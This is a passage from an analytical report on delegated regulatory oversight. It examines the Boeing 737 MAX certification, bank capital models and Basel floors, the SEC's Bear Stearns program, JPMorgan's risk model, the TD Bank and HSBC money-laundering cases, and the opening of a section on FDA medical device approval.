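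The FAA then ordered airlines to adopt procedures for countering the nose-down commands. It also estimated that the MAX would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the limit it considered acceptable, and projected about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet unless Boeing fixed the software. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

On March 10, 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 showed the nose pointing up at roughly 75 degrees during a normal climb. MCAS activated four times. The plane crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. It allowed the plane back into service in November 2020, with changes to the flight control system and pilot training.

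Maintenance and crew decisions also contributed to the Lion Air accident. But manufacturers should expect such failings, which do not explain why one bad reading could repeatedly force down the nose of a new airliner.

### How independent the checkers were

In 2016, near the height of the certification work, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Because the survey measured perceptions, it cannot show how often pressure changed a decision. But employees had good reason to understate the problem, since Boeing ran the survey itself.

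Boeing was under pressure to compete quickly with Airbus's A320neo, and senior MAX managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours of avionics testing from the program to save money.

The committee documented four instances in which authorized representatives on the MAX failed to represent the FAA's interests, but it conceded that not all of them broke FAA rules or guidance. This is more troubling than misconduct would have been, because it means a representative could learn of a serious danger, not tell the FAA, and still be following the rules.

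The FAA had few people to make up for this silence. Its Seattle office, which mainly oversees Boeing's airliner business, had about 40 employees according to the Congressional Research Service, or 47 according to World of Aviation's report on an inspector general's review. Aviación al Día (2025) cites a 2024 report that more than 1,000 Boeing employees performed duties for the agency. By either count, that is more than 20 Boeing employees for each FAA employee in the office.

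Review by FAA employees did not guarantee independence either. Several career officials described cases in which FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists at Boeing's request, including one about lightning protection on the 787 Dreamliner. In a draft 2020 survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, 49% believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% cited fear of retribution as a reason colleagues did not report problems.

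A separate investigation for the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee was about as critical as the earlier report, which one party's staff had written. The committee's staff concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. Those tests took place while the FAA was recertifying the plane, after both crashes and under worldwide scrutiny.

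### They followed the process

The Department of Transportation's inspector general audited the MAX's certification and concluded in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. This is the most important finding in the case because they followed that process and still certified a plane with a fatal flaw, so enforcing it would not be enough to fix the problem.

The finding is compatible with deception by Boeing employees. People can complete every step of a process, including submitting a safety assessment and having a qualified person review it, even if the assessment rests on a bad assumption or the reviewer knows something the FAA does not.

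According to the inspector general, FAA guidance did not adequately cover integrating new technology into an old aircraft model. The agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Engineers in the FAA's Boeing office struggled to balance certifying aircraft with overseeing the company, and the structure of the ODA unit did not ensure that its members were independent enough. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported that the auditors wanted changes beyond those the FAA had already made in response to the crashes.

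The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed to all of them. The inspector general's office still lists two as open, including one to update the rule for changed products, under which Boeing certified the MAX.

### Delegation, concealment or weak oversight

The Special Committee offered the best defense of the system. It called the certification process rigorous and effective, citing a fall in deaths on American airlines from 80.9 per 100 million passengers boarded in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019, a period when the FAA relied heavily on company employees. If delegation by itself made planes dangerous, the death rate would probably show some effect.

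The evidence is weaker than it looks because the rate covers only American carriers, which leaves out both MAX crashes. It also reflects better training, maintenance and air traffic control. The committee called its approach collaborative and said its task was not to find fault. Even so, decades of delegation without a comparable disaster suggest that something other than delegation went wrong on the MAX.

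Concealment may explain the certification failure. In January 2021 the Justice Department alleged that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS, and Boeing admitted responsibility. The officials who allowed Boeing to drop MCAS from the manual thought it was still the earlier, weaker version. The Fifth Circuit, which later heard the families' case, attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). But prosecutors tried only one individual, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022. The account of deliberate deception therefore rests on an admission Boeing made in a settlement.

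But concealment explains only part of the failure. Boeing was free to withhold much of what it did not disclose, such as the 10-second test. The FAA also knew about MCAS for more than four months before the second crash. By then it had estimated that the risk was far above its limit, and it chose to rely on revised procedures until new software was ready. The FAA was responsible for that decision, though it might have trusted pilots less if it had seen Boeing's simulator result.

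Delegation made concealment easier because the people most likely to alert the FAA to problems worked for Boeing. Regulators usually have nobody inside the companies they regulate, whereas the FAA had hundreds of representatives at Boeing. Some of them knew about the slow reaction in the simulator, the reliance on one sensor and the risk of repeated activation. But if the FAA had kept the MCAS review, its engineers would have started from the same Boeing assessment and from a four-second assumption that came from federal guidance, and they might well have approved MCAS too.

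Concealment probably contributed most directly to the first crash, and delegation removed the check most likely to have exposed the concealment. Weak oversight played a larger role in the second crash.

### What the certificate protected Boeing from

No federal statute makes FAA approval of an aircraft's design a bar to lawsuits by crash victims' families. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in the families' lawsuits, which left juries to decide only how much it owed. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that one federal jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer.

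Investors and customers have sued as well. Subsidiaries of Norwegian Air claim that Boeing induced them to buy the MAX by overstating its safety, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*. Investors accuse Boeing of concealing safety problems, but an appeals court reversed a ruling that had let them sue as a class, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*. The court based its decision on the standards for class actions.

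The certificate allowed Boeing to sell the plane abroad as well as in the United States, because countries generally accept one another's type certificates under bilateral agreements. Passengers in Indonesia and Ethiopia were therefore relying on findings that Boeing employees had made for an American agency.

The MAX is therefore a useful test of the idea that liability keeps firms careful. Boeing had no safe harbor from civil claims, so repealing one would not have saved the passengers. It could expect an accident to be ruinously expensive, and in the earlier worked example, a firm in that position takes precautions because they cost less than the expected liability. But managers can weigh a liability only if they believe the accident might happen, and Boeing's managers took assurance from its paperwork that pilots would cope.

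### The criminal case

The government charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA, not with building a dangerous aircraft. The certificate did not protect Boeing from the fraud charge, because the company had allegedly obtained its approval partly through that deception.

Boeing and the Justice Department settled the charge on the day prosecutors filed it, in January 2021, with a deferred prosecution agreement. The agreement required Boeing to have a program to prevent and detect fraud throughout the company. In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had breached the agreement "by failing to design, implement, and enforce" such a program, according to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. Boeing maintained that it had honored the terms.

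In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but the trial judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the Justice Department instead signed a non-prosecution agreement, which meant dropping the charge, and O'Connor granted its request to dismiss the case in November. Fortune (2025) reported that the agreement would cost Boeing a further $1.1 billion, divided among fines, payments to the victims' families, and spending on safety and quality.

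The agreement also let Boeing choose its own compliance consultant instead of requiring an independent monitor. Prosecutors had accused Boeing of failing to build a working compliance program, and the consultant would help assess its next one.

Some families fought the dismissal. Their lawyer wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that O'Connor found the agreement contrary to the public interest but saw no legal basis for blocking it. On March 31, 2026, the Fifth Circuit ruled that prosecutors had not violated the families' right to confer with them about the agreement. It also held that it had no jurisdiction to decide whether the dismissal served the public. In May, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors can revive the charge if Boeing breaches the new agreement.

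By September 2026, a $444.5 million fund for the estates of the 346 victims was ready to begin payments (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). That is an average of about $1.3 million per victim.

Like most large companies, Boeing thus avoided a conviction, even though prosecutors had judged that it broke its first promise of better compliance.

### Reform

In October 2018, weeks before the Lion Air crash, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of its power to delegate. Congress repealed those provisions in December 2020 in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act.

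The 2020 act kept delegation but added rules meant to protect the people who do the delegated work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act makes it unlawful to interfere with members of an ODA unit by putting undue pressure on them or giving them work unrelated to their certification duties. It also required the FAA to make extensive changes to the ODA program and its oversight of the program. Manufacturers must adopt FAA-approved safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks.

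The act also called for an expert panel, which reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. The panel's February 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

The panel found that Boeing's reorganization of its ODA unit had left fewer opportunities to interfere with the unit's members or retaliate against them. But Boeing could still punish members through salary decisions, where a law against pressure is hard to enforce, or through the rankings it used to choose whom to furlough.

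The written procedures of Boeing's safety management system matched the FAA's framework and the international one, so an inspector who checked only for that match would have passed the company. But employees found the procedures complex and constantly changing, and the procedures did not ensure that everyone understood their own part. The panel also saw a disconnect between senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture, and employees doubted that they could report problems openly without retaliation.

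In January 2024, while the expert panel was finishing its work, a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The four bolts meant to secure it were missing. Unlike the MCAS flaw, which was part of the approved design, this was a failure to build the plane as designed.

### Boeing gets its powers back

The FAA never entirely revoked Boeing's delegated authority. It took back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems, but Boeing's ODA unit continued its other work. In May 2022 the FAA renewed the authorization for three years rather than the standard five to make sure Boeing carried out "required improvements," according to Reuters' *FAA must address concerns before extending Boeing regulatory program, senator says*. The renewal was conditional on unit members being able to work without interference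 from management, according to Aviación al Día.

The authorization came up for renewal again in 2025. A letter from the Senate Commerce Committee cited continued reports of undue pressure. It also noted that the inspector general wanted the FAA to set specific, measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before regaining any delegated powers. The FAA had promised to set these criteria by the end of September 2025, about six months after its renewal decision was due. In May, the FAA renewed the authorization for another three years.

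In September 2025 the FAA began a trial in which it and Boeing alternated weeks issuing airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft. Over eight months, findings about production quality were comparable whichever of them issued the certificates, according to the FAA (2026). On July 20, 2026, the agency let Boeing resume issuing them for all planes of both types. It had also been relaxing the production cap it imposed after the Alaska Airlines accident, which had risen from 38 MAX jets a month to 47, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

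The alternating weeks were an improvement on taking Boeing's word, because the FAA could compare Boeing's findings with its own. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and they may be less strict when nobody is. Similar findings could also mean that both sides overlooked the same defects. The most important limit is that the trial concerned airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a plane matches its approved design. Every MAX whose MCAS relied on one sensor matched its approved design in that respect. The trial therefore provides no evidence on whether Boeing's representatives would now tell the FAA about a dangerous design, which is where delegation failed before.

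The FAA says the change will free its inspectors to look for problems earlier in production. It also continues to find violations. Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine in 2026 for a series of them, according to Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). In November the Transportation Department's inspector general opened a new audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reported.

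## Banks that measured their own risk and policed their own customers

Some large banks have had more control over their own compliance than Boeing, whose employees checked a design against rules the FAA had written. Under the capital standards known as Basel II, a bank with its supervisor's approval could use risk estimates from its own models to calculate how much capital the law required it to hold. Banks also have to police their customers. American law requires each bank to run a program to detect money laundering, but the bank largely decides what to monitor and how much to spend.

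### How a model sets the requirement

A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have invested plus the profits it has kept. It absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. If a bank has lent $100 and $92 of that came from depositors, its loans can lose $8 before it owes more than it owns. Bankers usually want less capital than regulators do, because the same profit on less capital gives shareholders a higher return.

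The Basel Committee, a body of central banks and supervisors, writes international standards that national regulators adopt. Under Basel II, a bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight and must hold capital of at least 8% of the weighted total. It can take the weight from a standard table, which sets it at 100% for a loan to a company without a credit rating. Or it can estimate the chance of the borrower defaulting within a year and enter it in the committee's formula, which approximates the loss in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse.

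The table gives the formula's results for a loan of 100 to a company. The loan runs for two and a half years, and the bank expects to lose 45% of it if the company defaults.

| Bank's estimate of the yearly chance of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30% | 2.4 |
| 0.5% | 70% | 5.6 |
| 1% | 92% | 7.4 |
| 2% | 115% | 9.2 |
| No estimate (standard table) | 100% | 8.0 |

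A bank that lowers its estimate of a borrower's probability of default from 1% to 0.5% can cut the capital it holds against the same loan by 1.8% of the loan amount. On 10 billion of such loans, that frees about 180 million.

Regulators had a good reason to allow this. A flat risk weight of 100% requires as much capital for a loan to a sound water company as for one to a struggling retailer, so a bank gains by lending to the retailer at a higher interest rate. Basing capital on estimates of default removes that incentive, and a bank knows its borrowers far better than a regulator does. The FAA defends delegation on similar grounds. But a bank that lowers an estimate by half a percentage point can reduce its required capital the same day, while an aircraft engineer gets no immediate reward for approving a bad design.

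### The SEC's voluntary program

In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offered large investment banks a similar arrangement, the Consolidated Supervised Entity program. Each bank owned a broker-dealer, a company that trades securities for customers and for itself. The broker-dealer could calculate its capital with mathematical models and scenario tests instead of the SEC's standard capital rule. In exchange, its parent company agreed to let the SEC supervise the whole group. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined under the SEC's direct supervision.

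According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), the banks volunteered because they wanted the more favorable capital treatment and because the European Union was about to restrict their business there unless an American regulator supervised their corporate groups. The SEC expected the new method to cut the deductions that broker-dealers took from their capital by about 40% on average.

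Rumors about Bear Stearns's finances spread from March 10, 2008. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged emergency funding on March 14, and JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy the firm on March 16. By its own figures, which the inspector general did not recalculate, Bear Stearns held more capital than required throughout its time in the program, including the week it collapsed.

Those requirements allowed heavy borrowing. The parent company had to hold capital of at least 10% of its risk-weighted assets, but its total assets were about 33 times its capital, so a fall of about 3% in their value would have wiped out the capital. Both figures are possible if the average risk weight was about 30% or less, ignoring differences in how capital is defined for each. An average that low understated the risk of a firm with large holdings of mortgage securities in 2008.

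Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, told Congress that Bear Stearns had been well capitalized and had suffered a run. He was partly right. The program required firms to plan for a year in which nobody would lend to them without collateral, but neither it nor the Basel standards considered that lenders might refuse even loans backed by high-quality collateral, as they did with Bear Stearns. The firm had as much as $21 billion in liquid assets in early March, against a requirement of $5 billion. But lenders do not usually run from a firm they believe can absorb its losses, and the price of Bear Stearns's bonds suggested that investors had begun to doubt that it could.

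The SEC's staff had seen many of the warning signs. They knew that the firm's mortgage holdings had grown beyond its internal limits, that its risk managers at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and that it had been slow to review its mortgage models and unable or unwilling to update them. They did not make it cut its mortgage holdings or its borrowing. The inspector general's expert, the finance professor Albert Kyle, found no sign that they had pressed it to raise more equity before March 2008. They had acted as though they had no mandate to do so while the capital ratio stayed above 10%. Meeting the requirement thus spared Bear Stearns both a penalty and intervention over the risks the staff had seen.

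Only three SEC monitors also followed each firm. The SEC approved four of the five firms, including Bear Stearns, before it had finished inspecting them. The program's rules called for outside auditors to review the firms' risk controls, but SEC staff let the firms' internal auditors do it. The SEC Office of Inspector General did not claim that any of these lapses caused the collapse, because its audit did not set out to determine the cause.

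Critics blamed the 2004 rule for the investment banks' borrowing. The standard rule required a broker-dealer either to keep its debts below 15 times its net capital or to hold net capital equal to at least 2% of certain amounts that its customers owed it. The new program had no leverage limit. A former director of the SEC division in charge blamed the losses at Bear Stearns and its competitors on inadequate capital and the lack of constraints on debt.

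Erik Sirri, who ran that division during the crisis, replied in 2009 that the SEC had not removed any leverage limit that applied to these firms. Their broker-dealers had long used the 2% test, so the 15-to-1 limit did not apply to them, and neither test covered the parent companies, whose leverage the critics were quoting. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that several of the firms had been more leveraged in 1998 than in 2006. The popular story that the SEC scrapped a cap and leverage then soared is mostly wrong. The program is still open to criticism, because in 2004 the SEC gained authority over the parent companies for the first time and chose to rely on risk-weighted ratios and the firms' models without capping leverage.

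SEC Chairman Cox ended the CSE program on September 26, 2008. In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work" and added that the firms' freedom to withdraw had weakened the SEC's mandate. By then the program had no firms left to supervise, because Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving to Federal Reserve supervision.

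### Whether German banks shaded their estimates

Researchers can test whether banks bias their models by comparing the banks' estimates of default with how many borrowers later default. A single collapse doesn't provide enough evidence. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) made this comparison for German banks in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. The banks moved to the model-based rules in stages, so the economists could also compare loans under those rules with loans that still carried standard risk weights.

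The banks' estimates were too low. In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. That is large relative to most corporate borrowers' chance of defaulting in a given year, which is only a percent or two. In the table above, a bank that reports a 0.5% chance of default when the true chance is 1% holds a quarter less capital than it should.

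The 2014 draft of *The limits of model-based regulation* reported that loans made under the model-based approach had higher default and loss rates than other loans, yet much lower risk weights. Banks also charged higher interest on these loans, so they probably knew the loans were riskier even as they reported them to supervisors as safer. The study period included a severe recession, which can make any honestly built model look optimistic, but a recession does not easily explain these differences between the two groups of loans.

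The published version adds that underreporting was worse at the banks that gained more from it. Innocent error would not explain that pattern. None of this proves that a particular bank lied. A team can produce a low risk estimate by choosing the defensible method that saves the most capital, which shrinks the bank's cushion just as lying would, even if nobody involved thinks of it as cheating.

Large banks gained at the expense of small ones, which seldom have the staff to build a model or enough loans to justify one. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) noted that banks have less discretion when their supervisors are more distant. They favor simpler tools such as a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets. The ratio is crude because it ignores risk weights, but this also makes it hard to game.

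### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns partly on the strength of its own reputation for managing risk. Four years later, it lost about $6 billion on a portfolio soon after adopting a new model that halved the portfolio's estimated risk.

The portfolio belonged to the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. Its London traders held large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. The bank measured the portfolio's risk with "value at risk," an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a few days in a hundred. In January 2012 the office's figure went over its limit. The bank raised the limit temporarily, and at the end of the month it approved a new model that reduced the figure from about $132 million to $66 million.

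The portfolio was no safer than before. The traders kept adding to it, and their reported risk stayed within a limit that they would have exceeded under the old model. In May the bank disclosed its first losses and went back to the old model, which nearly doubled its figure for first-quarter risk.

JPMorgan's own investigation found that the model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made prices look less volatile than they were. The error was unintentional, but the office had wanted a lower risk figure, and the bank's reviewers approved the model without noticing the mistake. Staff would probably have caught it sooner if it had doubled the measured risk, so a firm that measures its own risk can understate it without deliberate errors if it is slower to find mistakes that work in its favor.

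A Senate inquiry found that the bank had told its federal examiners about the breached limit and the new model's much lower figure, and that they asked no questions about either at the time. The examiners worked for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. After the losses, the inspector general of the Treasury Department, which houses the OCC, audited the OCC's supervision of trading and made five recommendations.

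### Capping what a low estimate can earn

Supervisors have responded by examining banks' models more closely. In 2017 the Basel Committee also agreed on an output floor, which works even if supervisors miss something. A bank that uses models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with the standard weights, and its final total cannot be lower than 72.5% of the standard result.

For a bank whose only business is the type of loan in the table, the standard requirement is 8.0 per 100 lent, so the floor is 0.725 × 8.0 = 5.8. The formula gives 5.6 if the bank estimates the chance of default at 0.5%, and 2.4 if it estimates 0.1%, but the bank must hold 5.8 in both cases. Lowering the estimate below about 0.55% does not further reduce what the bank must hold.

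In the worked example at the start of this report, a check had to catch missing precautions two times out of three before it changed the firm's behavior. The floor avoids that problem because it reduces what a bank can gain from a biased model. A supervisor doesn't have to prove, or even suspect, that the model is biased.

The floor makes a bank that really does lend only to very safe companies hold more capital than its risk warrants, so the bank may decide to make riskier loans for the same capital. A bank can also still understate its risk as long as its capital requirement stays above the floor. In the example, it could still report 0.6% for loans that default at 1%. And if a standard weight is much too low, the floor will be too low as well.

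The United States already has a stricter version. Moore & Van Allen's *Capital Recalibration* explains that the largest American banks must calculate their capital requirement both by the standard method and with their own models, then meet the higher of the two. This is in effect a floor at 100% of the standard result, though the two calculations do not cover exactly the same risks.

In March 2026 American regulators proposed replacing the two calculations with one. Banks could no longer use internal models for credit risk (the risk that borrowers default) or operational risk (losses from things like fraud and system failures), according to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*. This would go further than the Basel floor because it removes the estimates that banks could game. Banks could still use models for market risk, the danger that trading positions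 lose value. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) notes that they would need a supervisor's approval, and that each trading desk's models would have to prove robust.

The proposal, however, leaves out the output floor for market risk. American banks would keep using their own models for trading, where JPMorgan's model went wrong, with no floor under the result. Desk-by-desk approval is a safeguard, but it relies on supervisors to spot a model that understates risk, and they had been told about such a model in 2012.

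The proposal would also lower requirements overall, by about 5% according to the Chinese financial news service CFi.CN (2026). An earlier version might have raised them by as much as 20%. On December 1, 2026, EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize the rules. Its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, expected to finish by the end of the year.

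### TD Bank's flat budget

While capital rules require a bank to calculate a number, the Bank Secrecy Act requires every American bank to have an anti-money-laundering program with internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training, independent testing, and procedures for knowing its customers. A bank with a sound program has not broken the law just because a criminal evades it.

The core of a large bank's program is software that compares transactions with a set of rules, which bankers call scenarios. A scenario might look for a personal account that receives many cash deposits just below the $10,000 at which the bank must file a report. A match produces an alert, an analyst reviews it, and the bank reports any suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Each new scenario adds to the bank's spending on analysts, so the bank can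 save money by generating fewer alerts.

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, ran its anti-money-laundering program under what executives called a "flat cost paradigm," in which no department's budget was supposed to grow from year to year. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank admitted in its October 2024 guilty plea, the bank's profits rose about 26% between the 2018 and 2021 fiscal years, while spending on the American anti-money-laundering program fell slightly. The Canadian anti-money-laundering chief at the bank's parent acknowledged a "historical underspend" in a 2019 email. Both the chief and the officer responsible for the American program praised their own ability to work within the flat budget in their annual self-assessments. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) found that TD had knowingly spent an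 order of magnitude less than comparable banks, a finding the bank neither admitted nor denied.

From January 2018 to April 2024, the bank's software did not screen 92% of its transactions, which made up 74% of the total value, or about $18.3 trillion. The bank excluded all domestic electronic transfers between banks of the kind used for payroll and bills, most checks, and many other types of transactions. Much of this money was harmless, since most payroll transfers are legitimate, but the bank had decided years earlier not to screen these transactions and never systematically reviewed that decision.

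From at least 2014 until late 2022, TD added no new monitoring scenarios and removed at least nine. When it did begin to screen Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, it used two scenarios designed for wire transfers. These flagged customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. TD capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 over thirty days, so that activity could hardly ever trigger them.

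TD employees knew about the gap. Some proposed scenarios for domestic transfers after a 2012 risk assessment, and others raised the problem again in 2019 and 2020, without success. In 2021 a manager in the program told its lead technologist that criminals would see the bank as an "easy target." Colleagues joked in chat messages that criminals came because TD advertised itself as "America's Most Convenient Bank."

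Branch staff at TD Bank could see Da Ying Sze depositing cash, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, into other people's accounts. On one day in July 2020, he made a $372,000 cash transaction at one New York branch and a $290,000 transaction at another. He gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards. A branch manager told supervisors that the tellers no longer felt comfortable handling his transactions. Sze's network moved about $470 million through the bank, and he later said that TD had by far the most permissive policies of the many institutions he had tried.

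Internal reports on cash activity did repeatedly list companies in his network as outliers. They went only to the officer in charge of the American program, who told investigators that she had not read them carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too. According to FinCEN, her only comment was to ask for them quarterly instead of monthly.

TD Bank and its American parent company pleaded guilty to federal crimes, and TD became the first American bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. The criminal penalty was about $1.89 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), after a 20% reduction for partial cooperation and repairs to the bank's anti-money-laundering program. Prosecutors also required an independent monitor for three years. The OCC (2024) added a $450 million penalty and restricted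 the bank's growth. With other agencies' penalties, the total exceeded $3 billion, more than the bank's 2023 profit of about $2.3 billion.

The growth restriction may matter more than the fines. TD cannot expand its American balance sheet until it fixes its controls, and the OCC can force it to shrink by up to 7% for each year that it fails to do so. The flat budget was meant to save money, but the bank now loses business every year it lacks a working program. Governance Intelligence's *TD Bank earnings reflect price of governance and AML oversight failures* (2026) reported in April that the bank was still carrying out the reforms, although its adjusted profits had risen in 2025.

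### HSBC got a deferral

HSBC had made much the same choice more than a decade earlier. Its American bank put Mexico in its lowest risk category and therefore left more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican bank unmonitored. Drug cartels laundered at least $881 million through HSBC. In December 2012 it agreed to pay about $1.9 billion, roughly a month of its pre-tax profit, and to accept a monitor for five years. Prosecutors deferred the criminal charges and dropped them in 2017.

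TD's compliance staff had this example to learn from, and a more recent one. In February 2018 another American bank settled with the Justice Department, partly because it had stopped testing whether the thresholds in its scenarios were too high. TD's future head of American compliance assured an internal committee that TD did this testing for every scenario, but TD had effectively stopped by then. Over the next five years it tested one scenario out of about forty.

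The $1.9 billion HSBC settlement would have paid for a great many analysts, so it should have made a real compliance program look cheap, even if the penalty can be read as too lenient to deter anybody. TD's managers seem not to have compared the two costs. They had a budget target every year and apparently thought of prosecution as something that happened to other banks.

### What the examiners saw

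Unlike the FAA's small Seattle office, the OCC examined TD every year, and critics asked how it could have missed so much. In American Banker's *TD money-laundering scandal puts supervision back under the microscope*, the policy analyst Karen Petrou said examiners should have spotted the red flags years earlier, and that it was unclear whether they had noticed anything before 2023.

The facts TD admitted give a different and less comfortable answer. The OCC had noticed a good deal:

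- In 2013 it penalized the bank over a Ponzi scheme and told it to write procedures for adding new scenarios. Seven years later the bank's own auditors found that it still had none.
- In 2015 it told the bank to monitor high-risk customers more closely. The bank began the work, then shelved it, partly because of cost.
- In 2018 it criticized the bank's delays in upgrading its technology and linked them to nearly all of the program's outstanding problems.

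At examinations in 2017, 2018 and 2019, the bank's managers told the OCC that the scenarios for high-risk customers were in development, but the bank never put them into use. In July 2021 the managers told examiners that the bank was conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle, which was literally true.

The OCC therefore saw the weakness, asked the bank to fix it, and accepted progress reports instead. It is less clear whether the OCC knew how many transactions went unscreened. FinCEN found that senior compliance managers never told their supervisors the nature and extent of the gaps. The OCC could have asked the bank what share of transactions the software screened, but nothing in the public documents shows that it did. An OCC spokesperson declined to tell American Banker what supervisors had done over the years.

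The OCC's record at HSBC was similar. A 2012 Senate investigation found that OCC examiners had formally raised at least 83 problems with the bank's anti-money-laundering controls over about five years, and that the agency had taken no enforcement action until 2010. When a supervisor keeps recording problems without penalizing the bank, its records, like the bank's own compliance program, document effort while suspect money keeps moving.

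### Wrong numbers and empty programs

Gaming a risk measurement leaves different evidence from maintaining an empty compliance program. A biased estimate can eventually be checked against actual defaults, but proving the bias takes a lot of data. Suppose a bank predicts that 1% of its borrowers will default in a year and the true rate is 1.5%, the smaller of the errors found in Germany. With 1,000 borrowers, it should see about 15 defaults instead of the 10 it predicted. But a bank with a correct estimate of 1% would also see 15 or more about one year in twelve, by chance. With 10,000 borrowers, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, but the bank can still blame the economy, because borrowers tend to default together in a bad year. The economists detected the bias in Germany by comparing many loans across many banks. A supervisor looking at one bank may never be sure, and by the time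 the defaults occur, the bank already has too little capital.

Nobody counts the laundering that a bank fails to notice, so TD could have run an empty compliance program for years without a single bad statistic. But anyone with access can test such a program directly. If an examiner had picked five TD transactions at random and checked whether the software had screened them, the chance that it had screened all five was 0.08⁵, or about three in a million, because it screened only 8% of transactions. The examiner could have discovered the gap in an afternoon, but would have needed expertise to judge whether the bank had a good reason for it. Prosecutors now ask whether a compliance program works in practice, which can be measured numerically for transaction monitoring.

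An empty compliance program is much easier to detect than a manipulated risk estimate, provided that somebody tests how the program operates and does not just read its policies. It is also harder to excuse, because a modeler can defend a low estimate in good faith, but no theory of risk explains a Zelle monitoring scenario that cannot trigger an alert. Regulators can limit how much a bank gains from a low estimate without proving bias, as the output floor does. No equivalent floor exists for an empty program, so the supervisor has to test it and penalize the bank for any failures, preferably before they have continued for years.

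## Medical devices: how much protection a regulator's approval gives

The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX did not stop crash victims' families from suing Boeing. A patient injured by a heart catheter may be unable to sue its manufacturer, because Congress restricted what states can require of medical devices when it put the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in charge of them. How much protection a manufacturer gets depends on how closely the FDA reviewed its device. This seems fair as long as the review covered the design that caused the injury.

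### Approval and clearance

Before 1976, a company could sell a new medical device in the United States without the federal government's permission. About 2.2 million American women used the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to serious infections and at least 16 deaths. After that and other failures, Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments, which sort devices into three classes by risk. Elastic bandages are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II, and replacement heart valves in Class III.

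A new Class III device normally needs premarket approval. The company submits every study it knows of, a full description of the device and how it is made, and the proposed label. The FDA approves the device only if it finds a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. After approval, the company needs the FDA's permission for any change that would affect safety or effectiveness.

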